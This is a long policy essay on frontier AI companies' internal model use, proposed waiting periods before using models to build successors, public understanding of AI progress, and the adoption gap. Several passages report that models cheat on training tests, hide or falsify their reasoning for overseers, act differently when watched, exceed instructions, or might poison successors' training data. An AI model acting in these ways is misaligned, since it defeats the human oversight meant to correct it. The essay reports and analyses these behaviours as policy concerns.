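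The 60-day wait would probably delay advanced AI by months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calculated that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found a similar delay for superintelligence using a takeoff model from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project. The delay is longer than 60 days because the wait recurs with each generation, but it is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposal wouldn't provide that much time. All these figures depend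 on one group's model of a process nobody has observed, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high.

For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on improving future models. Gould and Bostock estimate that this would delay superintelligence by 37 days if Anthropic continued the policy. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically assumes that AI needs six more generations once self-improvement takes off, in which case the 14-day waits would total at most 84 days.

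According to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In Lifland's model, this delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is somewhat too low.

Competition partly explains why Anthropic waits 14 days but asks for a law requiring 60 to 90. CA23 (2026) expects in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that the company will have a lead of less than a month that it could use to slow down. A company with so short a lead would fall behind during a 90-day wait unless its rivals waited too.

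A waiting period does leave some potential unused, because the newest model isn't used for research until the period ends. If a government suddenly repealed a 90-day rule, companies could start using models with about 1.8 times the effective compute of their previous ones, or about 3.1 times if the pace of progress doubled. That jump is modest compared with the factors of a hundred or a thousand in the pause scenarios that worry people.

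The overhang would be larger if the rule also stopped companies from training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) rejects that version, partly because researchers would keep finding better methods while training runs waited, creating an algorithmic overhang. The proposal lets training continue, but for a fixed number of days it forbids any internal use of the new model except safety testing. The delay would start at 10 days and perhaps rise to 90.

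### Patel's amendment

On 2 December, Patel (2026) endorsed the waiting period in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* and proposed a stricter one. No company could use a model to build its successor until the public had been using that model for at least 90 days. For example, OpenAI could have started using GPT-4 to build its next model around the end of November 2022 under Amodei's rule, but not until the middle of June 2023 under Patel's, because the 90 days would have started at GPT-4's launch in March.

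Patel would let companies delay releasing a finished model while they build safeguards against cyberattacks and bioweapons. The public version could refuse to do advanced AI research so that foreign rivals couldn't use it for that. His rule would apply to the whole industry.

He thinks a rule is necessary because the gap between the models companies use internally and the ones they release will otherwise grow. When AI improves faster, a delay of the same number of months keeps more progress from the public. He also expects the delay to lengthen, because preparing a release takes work that doesn't help a company's research. The company has to build the safeguards and the user interface, settle matters with lawyers and cloud partners, and train the model in skills that an AI researcher doesn't need, such as making slides. Each new release may also put more people out of work and so provoke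 the government. And if companies are mainly after superintelligence, the income from today's models matters less and less to them.

*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reproduces figures that Patel cites from a leaked letter by the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic's staff account for about a third of Claude use, up from under a tenth in the first six months of 2026. The fund estimates that training, experiments and internal use of Claude take up over 70% of Anthropic's compute. Patel concludes that such companies are really in the business of recursive self-improvement and serve customers incidentally.

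Companies still have a financial reason to release their models. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, points out that companies recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Anthropic also has long computing contracts to pay for, and it launched important models in June, July and August. For now, the companies need customers too much to stop releasing models, but they could satisfy those customers with something weaker than their best model. A participant in the Whitfill thread expects them to keep the best agents for themselves and sell less capable ones, narrow specialists, or products that the agents have made. Patel's prediction seems plausible to me in that form, even if companies release models as often as before.

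### Danger from users and danger from the model

Patel's central argument is that a company that doesn't trust a model enough to let the public use it certainly shouldn't let the model design the next generation. He compares a company that does this to someone who thinks a pit bull is too dangerous for the park but leaves it at home with the baby. He adds that the problems a company has to solve before a release are a subset of those it has to solve before self-improvement. For example, monitors that can't catch a model helping with a bioweapon won't catch agents that are poisoning the training data of their successors.

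This argument is convincing when the danger comes from the model itself. On 28 September OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. A model that exceeds its instructions is at least as dangerous in a company's research cluster as on a customer's laptop. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before the delay.

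Some of the staff Mills interviewed have a similar worry. Models learn to cheat on the tests that reward them during training, and the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it for the people checking. Some staff think researchers can solve this, and others want to stop training new models. There has also been talk of keeping future models internal, which by Patel's logic would be the worst choice. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded part of the point, telling Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

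The comparison works much less well when the danger comes from users. A model that obeys every instruction is safe when a few thousand vetted employees use it, but dangerous when a billion strangers do, because some of them want to hurt people. In June, the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because it was concerned about hacking. The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, calls this the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Altman told staff that OpenAI would begin with a short list of trusted partners and that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

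In the clearest case, Anthropic and OpenAI announced jointly in early December that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and they are withholding the methods and the names of the algorithms. Patel's rule would have required them to offer such models to the public for 90 days before using them in AI research. Safeguards would have been the only protection against people asking for the same attacks. Companies and governments need time to replace the weak cryptography, and an early release would have given that time to attackers instead.

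Patel could answer that a company should finish better safeguards first and keep the model out of its research until then. That is consistent, but if nobody can build safeguards that hold against determined users, his rule becomes an indefinite ban on using the best models for AI research. This is a serious objection for someone who accepts Amodei's reasons against a pause. AdamYedidia, who would rather stop frontier development altogether, likes the amendment anyway.

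The two companies also made their discoveries separately, so secrecy by one would have protected the world only until the other found the same thing. Other developers may not be far behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, remarks that some new AI abilities could have terrifying consequences if closed American models didn't have a large lead. Holding a model back is useful if defenders use the extra time. In this case they have begun to, with US agencies and several large technology companies urging a rapid move to newer cryptography.

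### What ninety days of public use would teach

Patel expects his rule to help companies improve alignment by trial and error, alert the public and governments, keep the leading company from gathering too much power, and weaken the race.

Public use exposes a model to more kinds of request than any alignment test, but AdamYedidia doubts that 90 days of public use without problems would prove a model safe for self-improvement. Patel's own proposal contains one good reason to agree. If the public version refuses to do advanced AI research, users will never see how the model behaves when it does, which is what the company most needs to know. Customers also don't run thousands of agents inside the developer's own data centre with access to training data. And if models can recognise when people are watching and adjust their behaviour, as Mills's sources believe, good conduct in public is even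 weaker evidence. OpenAI learned its most useful lessons of the summer from its own staff's use of a long-running model.

A rule requiring companies to share their best models with the public would do more to limit the concentration of power. A company couldn't keep a model with superhuman hacking or strategic skills to itself for long. But if the public version refused to do AI research, only the company could use the model for that, and it would still have the most chips.

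The effect of Patel's rule on the race is uncertain. A 90-day delay for everyone reduces the advantage of finishing first, since the winner can't immediately use its model to get further ahead, but publicity speeds the race up. One participant in an online discussion ranked a company's options from the least to the most they would speed up AI: building nothing, building in complete secrecy, building something competitors hear about, staging public demonstrations, and releasing a model with a lot of publicity. The investment boom after ChatGPT fits that ranking. Patel's rule would ensure that rivals saw every important model at least 90 days before its owner could use it to build the next.

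Patel's rule could also make releases more careless, because each week of testing before the launch would delay the company's own research by a week, giving its managers a new reason to launch early. Under Amodei's rule, a company loses nothing by testing a model for a few more weeks after the wait has begun. Regulators could counter the pressure to launch early by requiring an independent safety review before the waiting period starts, which Amodei's other principles would partly provide.

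### Access short of release

Staged access, which the government requested for GPT-5.6, limits a model to selected users at first, so that defenders can test their systems before attackers get the same tool. It also costs the company money, and Ball doubts that it can last, because companies wouldn't build a $100 billion data centre to serve about a hundred approved firms. Mills describes a variant in which the company keeps its strongest model internal and sells the model's work through products for business, science or mathematics. Customers would get results, but outside researchers would learn much less about the model than from using it directly.

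Developers can also give outside evaluators internal access. Amodei wants the law to require evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has already given such access to six METR staff, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. METR's assessment of Anthropic was heavily redacted, but the evaluators had seen the evidence themselves, and their conclusion about faster progress reached the public. The arrangement therefore narrowed the internal-external gap a little without a public release of the model.

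Evaluators also need to know when a company had a model. In annawang's scheme, a developer would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each version, and the waiting period would start that day. Any version substantially more capable than the last model to complete a waiting period would need its own, so a company couldn't avoid the rule through a series of small improvements. The auditor could allow early use in an emergency, such as when the developer needs a repaired model to stop a harmful one.

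Companies can also publish reports on models they haven't released. This costs them little, gives users nothing new to misuse, and warns governments before a launch. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages. But in September Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a sentence that Brittney Ball (2026) highlighted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. If a government required such reports on a fixed schedule and let evaluators point out omissions, it would get much of the warning that Patel wants from a release, but while the model was still inside the company.

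## The gap between what AI can do and what the public believes

Another argument for early release is that it lets the public learn what AI can do by using it. Few voters will read a risk report that runs to hundreds of pages, but many have tried a chatbot. This argument concerns what people believe about AI, so it would hold even if all AI chips were already in use. If people underrate AI for years and then discover their mistake all at once, investment, rivalry and hurried regulation will arrive together, perhaps just as AI becomes dangerous.

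### What early attention is worth

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argued that if safety researchers held back techniques that make AI useful, people would "implicitly underestimate the capabilities of AI systems for longer". Progress would be slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once people saw that they had been wrong. He was defending research on human feedback, though, not product launches. He also thought GPT-4 would have shown the public what AI could do anyway, so on his view ChatGPT deserves little credit for that.

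A discussion forum post written after ChatGPT's release was more favorable to OpenAI. Its writer described the company's approach as deploying early to lengthen the time between the world taking AI seriously and humans losing control of it, and said this now seemed "less crazy". ChatGPT had made it much easier for the writer to think concretely about the danger. The writer accepted that the release had spurred competitors, but thought an equivalent product would have done so whenever it appeared, possibly with more technology and compute ready to use. The post did not recommend a particular release schedule.

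The forum writer's version of the argument can be put as a subtraction:

preparation time gained = weeks by which people take AI seriously sooner − weeks by which dangerous AI arrives sooner

If Christiano is right about GPT-4, ChatGPT gained at most 15 weeks of public attention to AI, the time between the two launches. Subtracting his estimate that ChatGPT brought AGI forward by one to four weeks leaves a net gain of 11 to 14 weeks. Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks leaves between a gain of seven weeks and a loss of one. This subtraction treats a week of attention in 2023 as equal to a week shortly before AGI, which hardly anyone in this debate believes.

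### American opinion before and after ChatGPT

The Pew Research Center has asked American adults since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the full series of results, and its *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) tracks how many people have heard a lot about AI over time.

| Year | Have heard "a lot" about AI | More concerned than excited |
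|---|---|---|
| 2021 | not available | 37% |
| 2022 | 26% | 38% |
| 2023 | 33% | 52% |
| 2024 | 40% | 51% |
| 2025 | 47% | 50% |
| 2026 | 48% | 52% |

Pew took its 2022 readings in December, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so its last measurement from before the release is the 2021 figure of 37%. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) reports a survey of 11,201 people conducted from 31 July to 6 August 2023. Concern had risen 14 points since December 2022.

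Growing familiarity alone doesn't explain the rise. In December 2022, 31% of people who had heard a lot about AI were more concerned than excited, compared with 39% of those who had heard a little and, by subtraction, about 46% of those who had heard nothing. If people had only moved from the less informed groups to the better informed ones, concern in 2023 would have been

33% × 31% + 56% × 39% + 10% × 46% ≈ 37%

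which is slightly less than before. So the whole increase came from changes of mind among people at the same level of familiarity. By the summer, 47% of those who had heard a lot and 58% of those who had heard a little were mostly concerned. Something they learned in those eight months worried them, although the survey can't separate ChatGPT from GPT-4 or from the news coverage of both.

Politicians and AI researchers became much more active in the same year. On 22 March 2023, a week after GPT-4's launch, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training stronger systems for six months. Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May. Two weeks later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Seven companies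 made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and two days later 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England.

ChatGPT wasn't responsible for everything on this list. The open letter named GPT-4, and the European Union's AI Act, which negotiators agreed on that December, was first proposed in April 2021. Still, so many governments probably wouldn't have taken up the subject within a year if language models had remained a tool for programmers. In January 2023, a participant in Christiano's online exchange with Habryka had suggested that a wave of startling products might make ordinary people more supportive of regulation and more inclined to take AGI seriously. The forum writer also found the public more receptive than expected, but cautioned that the most receptive people would respond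 first.

Overall public concern about AI hardly changed after 2023, although AI went from answering questions to carrying out hours of work alone. Adults under 30 were an exception. The share of them who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults of all ages. The share of all adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years also rose, from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. In 2023, Pew found that 63% of people who had heard of ChatGPT expected chatbots to have little or no effect on their own jobs, TechNewsWorld reported, but that result isn't directly comparable because the question was different.

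Worry is also a poor measure of how much people think AI can do, because a person can be worried about AI and still badly underestimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a spring 2026 survey that asked several groups about AI's effect on the United States over 20 years. It found that 57.5% of AI experts expected the effect to be positive, compared with 42% of the public, but the public expected AI to improve much more slowly than the experts did.

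### Forecasts after years of releases

Forecasts test beliefs about capability more directly. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts on 24 October. The public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who writes about AI and had been more bullish than most, underestimated it too.

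| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd's own) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd's own) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
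| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 to 3.5 hours (public, experts and superforecasters) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Year in which AI solves an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 (AI researchers, in December 2024) | 2026 |

Todd's two scores come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which has about 1,400 members of the public. Most had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, so the typical American may be further behind.

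The panel's answers about long tasks suggest where the public goes wrong. When the spring survey opened, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The public's median forecast for the end of the year was 3 hours, which was close to the experts' forecast and implies one doubling in about eight months. Reaching 8 hours would take less than one and a half more doublings, so at the same pace AI would do it around the end of 2027. The public's median forecast for 8 hours was 2037, against 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. Medians for separate questions needn't be perfectly consistent, but a ten-year gap suggests that many people accepted the recent pace and expected it to end soon.

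The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25, although all three groups could try the same released models during those nine months.

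Forecasts of AI's forecasting ability followed the same order. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, compares AI systems with superforecasters. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to win by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models had roughly caught up. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute compares improving models with a human baseline from 2024. Good Judgment sells the services of superforecasters and so has an interest in the answer, but an old baseline is a real weakness. The models were also reported to have caught up with superforecasters, not beaten them, so the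 forecasts of 2028 could still be about right.

People were also underestimating AI before ChatGPT. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looks back at a 2022 forecasting tournament. Language models later did much better than the participants had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and superforecasters were the furthest off. People evidently still underestimate AI after three years of frequent releases.

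Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in a survey was accurate on most tests. Respondents expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 and the result was 40.7%, though their forecast for a test of hacking was 20 points too low. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Someone who ignored AI and planned for an ordinary 2026 made few practical mistakes.

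These are mostly predictions, and a person could know exactly what today's models do and still misjudge next year's. Todd did so in early 2025. It was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Trying the latest chatbot wouldn't have settled the question. Releasing models corrects beliefs about what they can do now, but people have to work out for themselves how fast AI is improving.

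### The model people have tried

Even current AI abilities are hard to judge from a free product. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) found that 44% of American adults used ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier. About a quarter used a chatbot daily, and half used none.

People who do use AI chatbots have often tried a weak one. In December 2023, Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies AI at work, reported that when he asked audiences which version they had used, almost everyone raised a hand for the free ChatGPT and almost no one for GPT-4, which had been on sale for nine months (quoted in Willison, 2023). Mollick suspected that giving away the "bad" AI made people miss why a minority found the technology so important.

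The difference had grown by 2026. Willison (2026) noted in April that ChatGPT's voice mode still ran on a model from the GPT-4o era, although many people would assume that the AI they can talk to is the smartest one. He quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said that the voice mode fumbled simple questions in Instagram videos while OpenAI's best paid coding model could work for an hour on a large programming job. In a CNN story carried by KRDO, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni compared the free version to an inexperienced intern and the paid version to a seasoned one.

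A disappointing release can lead people to underestimate AI. After OpenAI's clumsy launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, one commentator feared that the main result would be a false sense of security among officials such as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. The commentator may have overestimated the effect of one bad week, but the concern is plausible because people remember a disappointing product more easily than a benchmark.

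Something like the sudden correction Christiano described had already happened on a small scale in January 2025. OpenAI had been offering o1 to paying customers for four months, but many people first saw a reasoning model when DeepSeek released one for free, and Nvidia's share price fell sharply. Investors were reacting partly to DeepSeek's low costs, so the example is imperfect. Still, companies had been releasing models step by step for two years, and this hadn't prevented the surprise.

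Companies could reduce this problem by letting everyone use their best model for a few sessions a month. That would use computing power they can now sell, and with chips as scarce as they were in 2026, a company would probably cut this kind of offer first.

### Investors learn first

When a released product shows people what AI can do, investors react faster than voters. Eisfeldt and colleagues found that share prices moved in favour of the companies most exposed to AI within two weeks of ChatGPT's release. Pew's survey that December recorded almost no change in public concern. Opinion did not shift until the following summer, and the executive order on AI came that autumn.

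Early investment is part of the aim in Christiano's argument, because money invested while models are weak can't arrive in a rush later. The objection is that investors respond to good news about AI within days and with billions of dollars, while a worried public can only press its government to act.

But holding a product back wouldn't have kept investors ignorant. Microsoft was negotiating with OpenAI before the public had seen ChatGPT. A company that seeks funding has to show investors its best work, so secrecy mainly keeps voters, journalists and most legislators uninformed. This seems to me the best argument for releasing models to inform the public. It applies to models that already exist and gives no reason to build the next one sooner.

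### Sutskever's change of mind

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, might have been expected to disagree. He left in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion by the time of *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). The company planned a "straight shot" to superintelligence, without selling weaker products on the way.

When Patel asked in that interview whether this was still the plan, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He still liked the idea of staying out of the market, where competition forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said that timelines might be long, and that he now saw much value in having the most powerful AI out in the world. He said reading an essay about what AI will do can't compare with seeing an AI do it. Over the past year he had begun to put more weight on deploying AI incrementally and in advance,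 and he said this might change his company's plans.

He reasoned that future AI is very hard to imagine, even for most people who build it. He compared this to discussing old age when you are young. You can talk about frailty, but you return at once to a reality without it. So, he said, "you've got to be showing the thing." He predicted that as AI became visibly more powerful, governments and the public would want to act, and competing companies would grow much more worried about safety and begin to work together.

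Sutskever's remarks carry some weight because his company had been organised around the opposite plan. But they support a weaker claim than OpenAI's 2023 position, because he talked about showing powerful systems before they become overwhelming and said nothing about building them sooner. He added that even the straight shot would have ended in a gradual release, so the open question was which system to release first. He also thought that mistakes keep today's AI from feeling powerful. If so, an early, error-prone product may lead people to underestimate AI, as the free chatbots seem to have done.

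Part of his prediction came true within a year, when OpenAI paused training and Amodei called for a slowdown. But OpenAI was alarmed mostly by how unreleased models behaved in its own tests. Companies can become frightened of their models without releasing them, but everyone else needs some way to see what those models can do.

### Showing AI without selling it

People can sometimes see what AI can do without a product being released. One proposal from an online discussion is to build interactive demonstrations, and the nonprofit CivAI already makes software intended to give people an intuitive sense of AI's risks. A legislator could watch an AI agent break into a test computer without anyone else gaining the ability to do it. The online proposal would also require AI companies to tell governments when they expect a large increase in capabilities.

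Writing can work better than Sutskever allows. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress from Lifland's group, reportedly reached Vice President JD Vance, though it is harder to tell whether it changed any policy. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario described, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he reviewed. Its readers got a better idea of what 2026 would be like than most people who had only used the AI products of 2025.

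Developers can also inform the public by publishing a model's results without releasing the model. By October 2026, OpenAI had published an unreleased model's work on hundreds of open mathematical problems. Mathematicians could check the proofs, and the public learned that AI had passed a level that the researchers surveyed in 2024 hadn't expected it to reach for 30 years. Nobody outside the company could use the model to cause harm. But a proof means little to most people, who have to take a mathematician's word for its importance. Rivals and investors also learned at least as much as voters did.

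The main weakness of demonstrations and reports is that people have good reason to distrust a company's description of its own unreleased product. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted the advances in mathematics, and Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy". Anyone can test a released model. Independent evaluators such as METR can make claims about an unreleased one somewhat more credible, if companies let them examine it and publish what they find.

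No evaluation has reached anything close to the 44% of American adults who use ChatGPT. Demonstrations and outside evaluations could still teach officials most of what they would learn from a launch, because officials are few and can be briefed. They could also cover models that are too dangerous to sell. The general public has no good substitute for a launch yet, but a launch matters only if it lets ordinary people use something close to the best model, which a free product two years out of date doesn't do.

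## The gap between what AI can do and how people use it

People can learn from a launch what AI can do and still not change how they work. Since the end of 2025, OpenAI has called this adoption gap the "capability overhang". Altman's 2023 argument was about idle chips and a dangerous jump in AI capabilities, whereas the new one is about products already on sale.

### What OpenAI measured

Fidji Simo, who heads OpenAI's products, announced the theme in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*. On January 18, OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defined the capability overhang as the difference between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. Three days later, OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defined it as the difference between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. OpenAI's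 figures nearly all measure use, which can differ from value, since a person may use AI all day and gain little, or save a week with one short answer.

OpenAI found that a typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much "thinking" as a typical user. It measured thinking in reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while it works out an answer, and compared the subscriber at the 95th percentile with the median one. All of them were on the $20-a-month Plus plan, so they had the same models and tools. Power users used almost three times as much thinking per message, so they must also have sent more than twice as many messages. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as much thinking as the typical subscriber, even without counting Codex, the company's coding agent.

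These ratios compare users with one another. Heavy users of almost any product use it several times as much as the median customer, and a subscriber who mostly wants recipes may have no hard questions to ask. OpenAI conceded that its measure is an imperfect proxy because it doesn't show the limit of what the tools can do. Better evidence comes from the company's December report, *The state of enterprise AI* (2025). Among monthly users of ChatGPT on paid company plans, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never tried a reasoning model. They had access to these tools but apparently hadn't found out whether they were useful.

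The comparison between countries is weaker evidence. Among more than 70 countries with many ChatGPT users, subscribers in the leading countries used three times as much thinking as those in the lagging ones. But the highest averages were in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam, where $20 a month is a larger share of income. OpenAI says in its note on methods that people who pay for Plus in poorer countries may be unusually keen users. The threefold gap may therefore have more to do with who subscribes than with how well a country uses AI.

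OpenAI proposed to close the gap partly by publishing data on AI's economic effects, offering a free version of ChatGPT with advertising and making its tools easier to customise. Its programme for governments, OpenAI for Countries, offers AI for schools and universities, skills certificates, help for start-ups and projects in health and cybersecurity. Several of its agreements with governments also include data centres. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who heads the programme, warned in OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) that a few countries could pull ahead while others fell behind in ways that would be hard to reverse.

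### The 2023 and 2026 meanings compared

| | Compute overhang (2023) | Capability overhang (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What lies unused | Chips that developers could put into AI | Abilities of models already on sale |
| Who could use it | AI developers | Individuals, companies and governments |
| Feared harm | A takeoff too fast for people to manage | Lost growth, and benefits that go to a few |
| Remedy | Build powerful AI sooner | Use existing AI more |
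| Effect on chips | Fewer are idle when powerful AI arrives | Developers need more of them |

The two arguments conflict in the last row. OpenAI wrote in *AI for self empowerment* that the usefulness of AI will scale directly with compute, and it equated seven times the thinking with seven times the computing power. By that measure, bringing every typical Plus subscriber to a power user's level would take seven times the compute that OpenAI now uses for them. The company's total compute has roughly tripled each year, so a sevenfold increase equals about 21 months of growth. Chips that serve ChatGPT's users add to the stock that a new AI could take over, which was the danger in Altman's footnote.

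The new meaning of overhang, the gap between what AI can do and how people use it, also gives little reason to release stronger models early, since each launch at first widens that gap. The best counterargument is that better models attract more use. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) tracked business customers from April to November, a period with three major launches. Weekly requests per active user to the most advanced models rose 3.5-fold, while requests of all kinds rose only 1.4-fold, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026).

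The economists also checked whether use grew fastest in the departments where the models had improved most at the work people do. Across 19 departments, the correlation was 0.34. That would explain about 12% of the variation, and with so few departments it could easily be due to chance. People clearly moved to the newer models, but it is much less clear that this was because the models had improved at their particular work.

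Slow adoption also casts doubt on another part of the 2023 case, Altman's expectation that people would adapt to each system as it came. OpenAI first released Codex in April 2025. More than a year later, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) found that fewer than 1% of active users with personal accounts had used it in the previous four weeks, so most of them had had no chance to adapt to it. If adaptation takes years, that is a fair argument for releasing an agent as soon as it is safe, but not for releasing its successors every few months.

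### Low use or a weak product

The technology analyst Benedict Evans argues in *How will OpenAI compete?* that talk of a capability gap is "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit". Product-market fit means that a product meets a need well enough for customers to keep coming back. Evans points out that only 5% of ChatGPT's users pay and that 80% sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. He adds that a better model may not help people who can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT this week, because a chatbot may be the wrong product for them.

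Evans goes too far when he infers that these users use ChatGPT a couple of times a week at most. A thousand messages a year is 19 a week, and some users joined partway through the year. But his main complaint doesn't depend on that inference. He objects that a company that blames low use on an adoption gap can leave its customers to fix it.

Other companies have used the same explanation. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote of a "model overhang", meaning that people will unlock some of a model's abilities only later, through better prompts, further training or the right application. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Nadella argues AI's real problem isn't capability* reported this as a claim that people haven't yet learned to use AI. When Simo published her plan, The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* concluded that the industry had settled on the message that its models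 were more capable than the people using them. It added that OpenAI needed much better agents to justify the higher prices it was reportedly considering.

Simo concedes a good deal to Evans in her plan. She wrote that raw intelligence wouldn't be enough and that OpenAI had to turn it into usefulness, which makes closing the gap the company's job. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, put more of the responsibility on customers. After the January meeting in Davos, she wrote that messy data, complicated systems and doubts about returns were holding companies back, and she called this "a change-management challenge, not a belief gap" (Estrada, 2026, *There's a 'mismatch' between AI's abilities and the value companies are capturing*).

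A third possibility is that the models still lack abilities that the work requires. Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that companies should find it easier to hire AI workers than people, so low spending on AI suggests that it can't yet do the jobs. He noted that developers were still training models separately in skills such as using Excel, which would be pointless if the models could learn on the job.

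The best reply to both Patel and Evans is a comparison by Johnston and colleagues of three groups with access to the same agent, Codex, in June 2026. Almost all OpenAI employees used it every week. Among outside users, 17.3% of those on company plans and fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts had used it in the previous four weeks. If use depended only on what a model can do, these rates would be much closer. Johnston and colleagues attribute the difference to users' surroundings, such as whether the agent can reach the right files, whether managers expect people to use it and whether somebody has time to check its work.

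This is stronger evidence against Patel's explanation than against Evans's. OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters came to rely on agents too, so the models can evidently do useful work outside programming. But the researchers worked for OpenAI or were its paid contractors, and its employees are an unusually favourable group to study. They know the models well, face no limits on use and often helped to build the tools, so Codex could suit them and still be a poor fit for a dentist's office. The number of Codex users rose more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, while OpenAI launched desktop apps and opened Codex to people on its free plan. Some of the low use was therefore probably due to a product problem that OpenAI had begun to fix.

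Outsiders also believe much of the potential is real. Mollick (2026), in *The Overhang*, uses the term in OpenAI's new sense and argues that September's best models could already transform large parts of the economy, although people barely use them. He asked one to make a trailer for his book and only then discovered that it could operate professional 3D software. His projects were mostly demonstrations that he chose and guided, so they are better evidence of what an expert can get from the models than of what an ordinary company would.

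### Whether firms could catch up all at once

If the abilities are real, many firms might start using them at the same time, and the economy could then change abruptly without any new model. OpenAI doesn't expect this. In its November 2025 statement, it said that little about the world changed when computers passed the popular idea of the Turing test by holding a conversation like a person's. It expected daily life to stay surprisingly constant because the way people live has so much inertia.

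Yet adoption inside OpenAI was rapid. Johnston and colleagues tracked how much of each department's AI output came from Codex instead of ChatGPT. In departments such as legal and recruiting, the share rose from close to zero in January 2026 to about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month. At the time, the company was running training sessions and urging everyone to use agents. Employees in these departments switched faster than the engineers had, presumably because they could copy methods that already worked.

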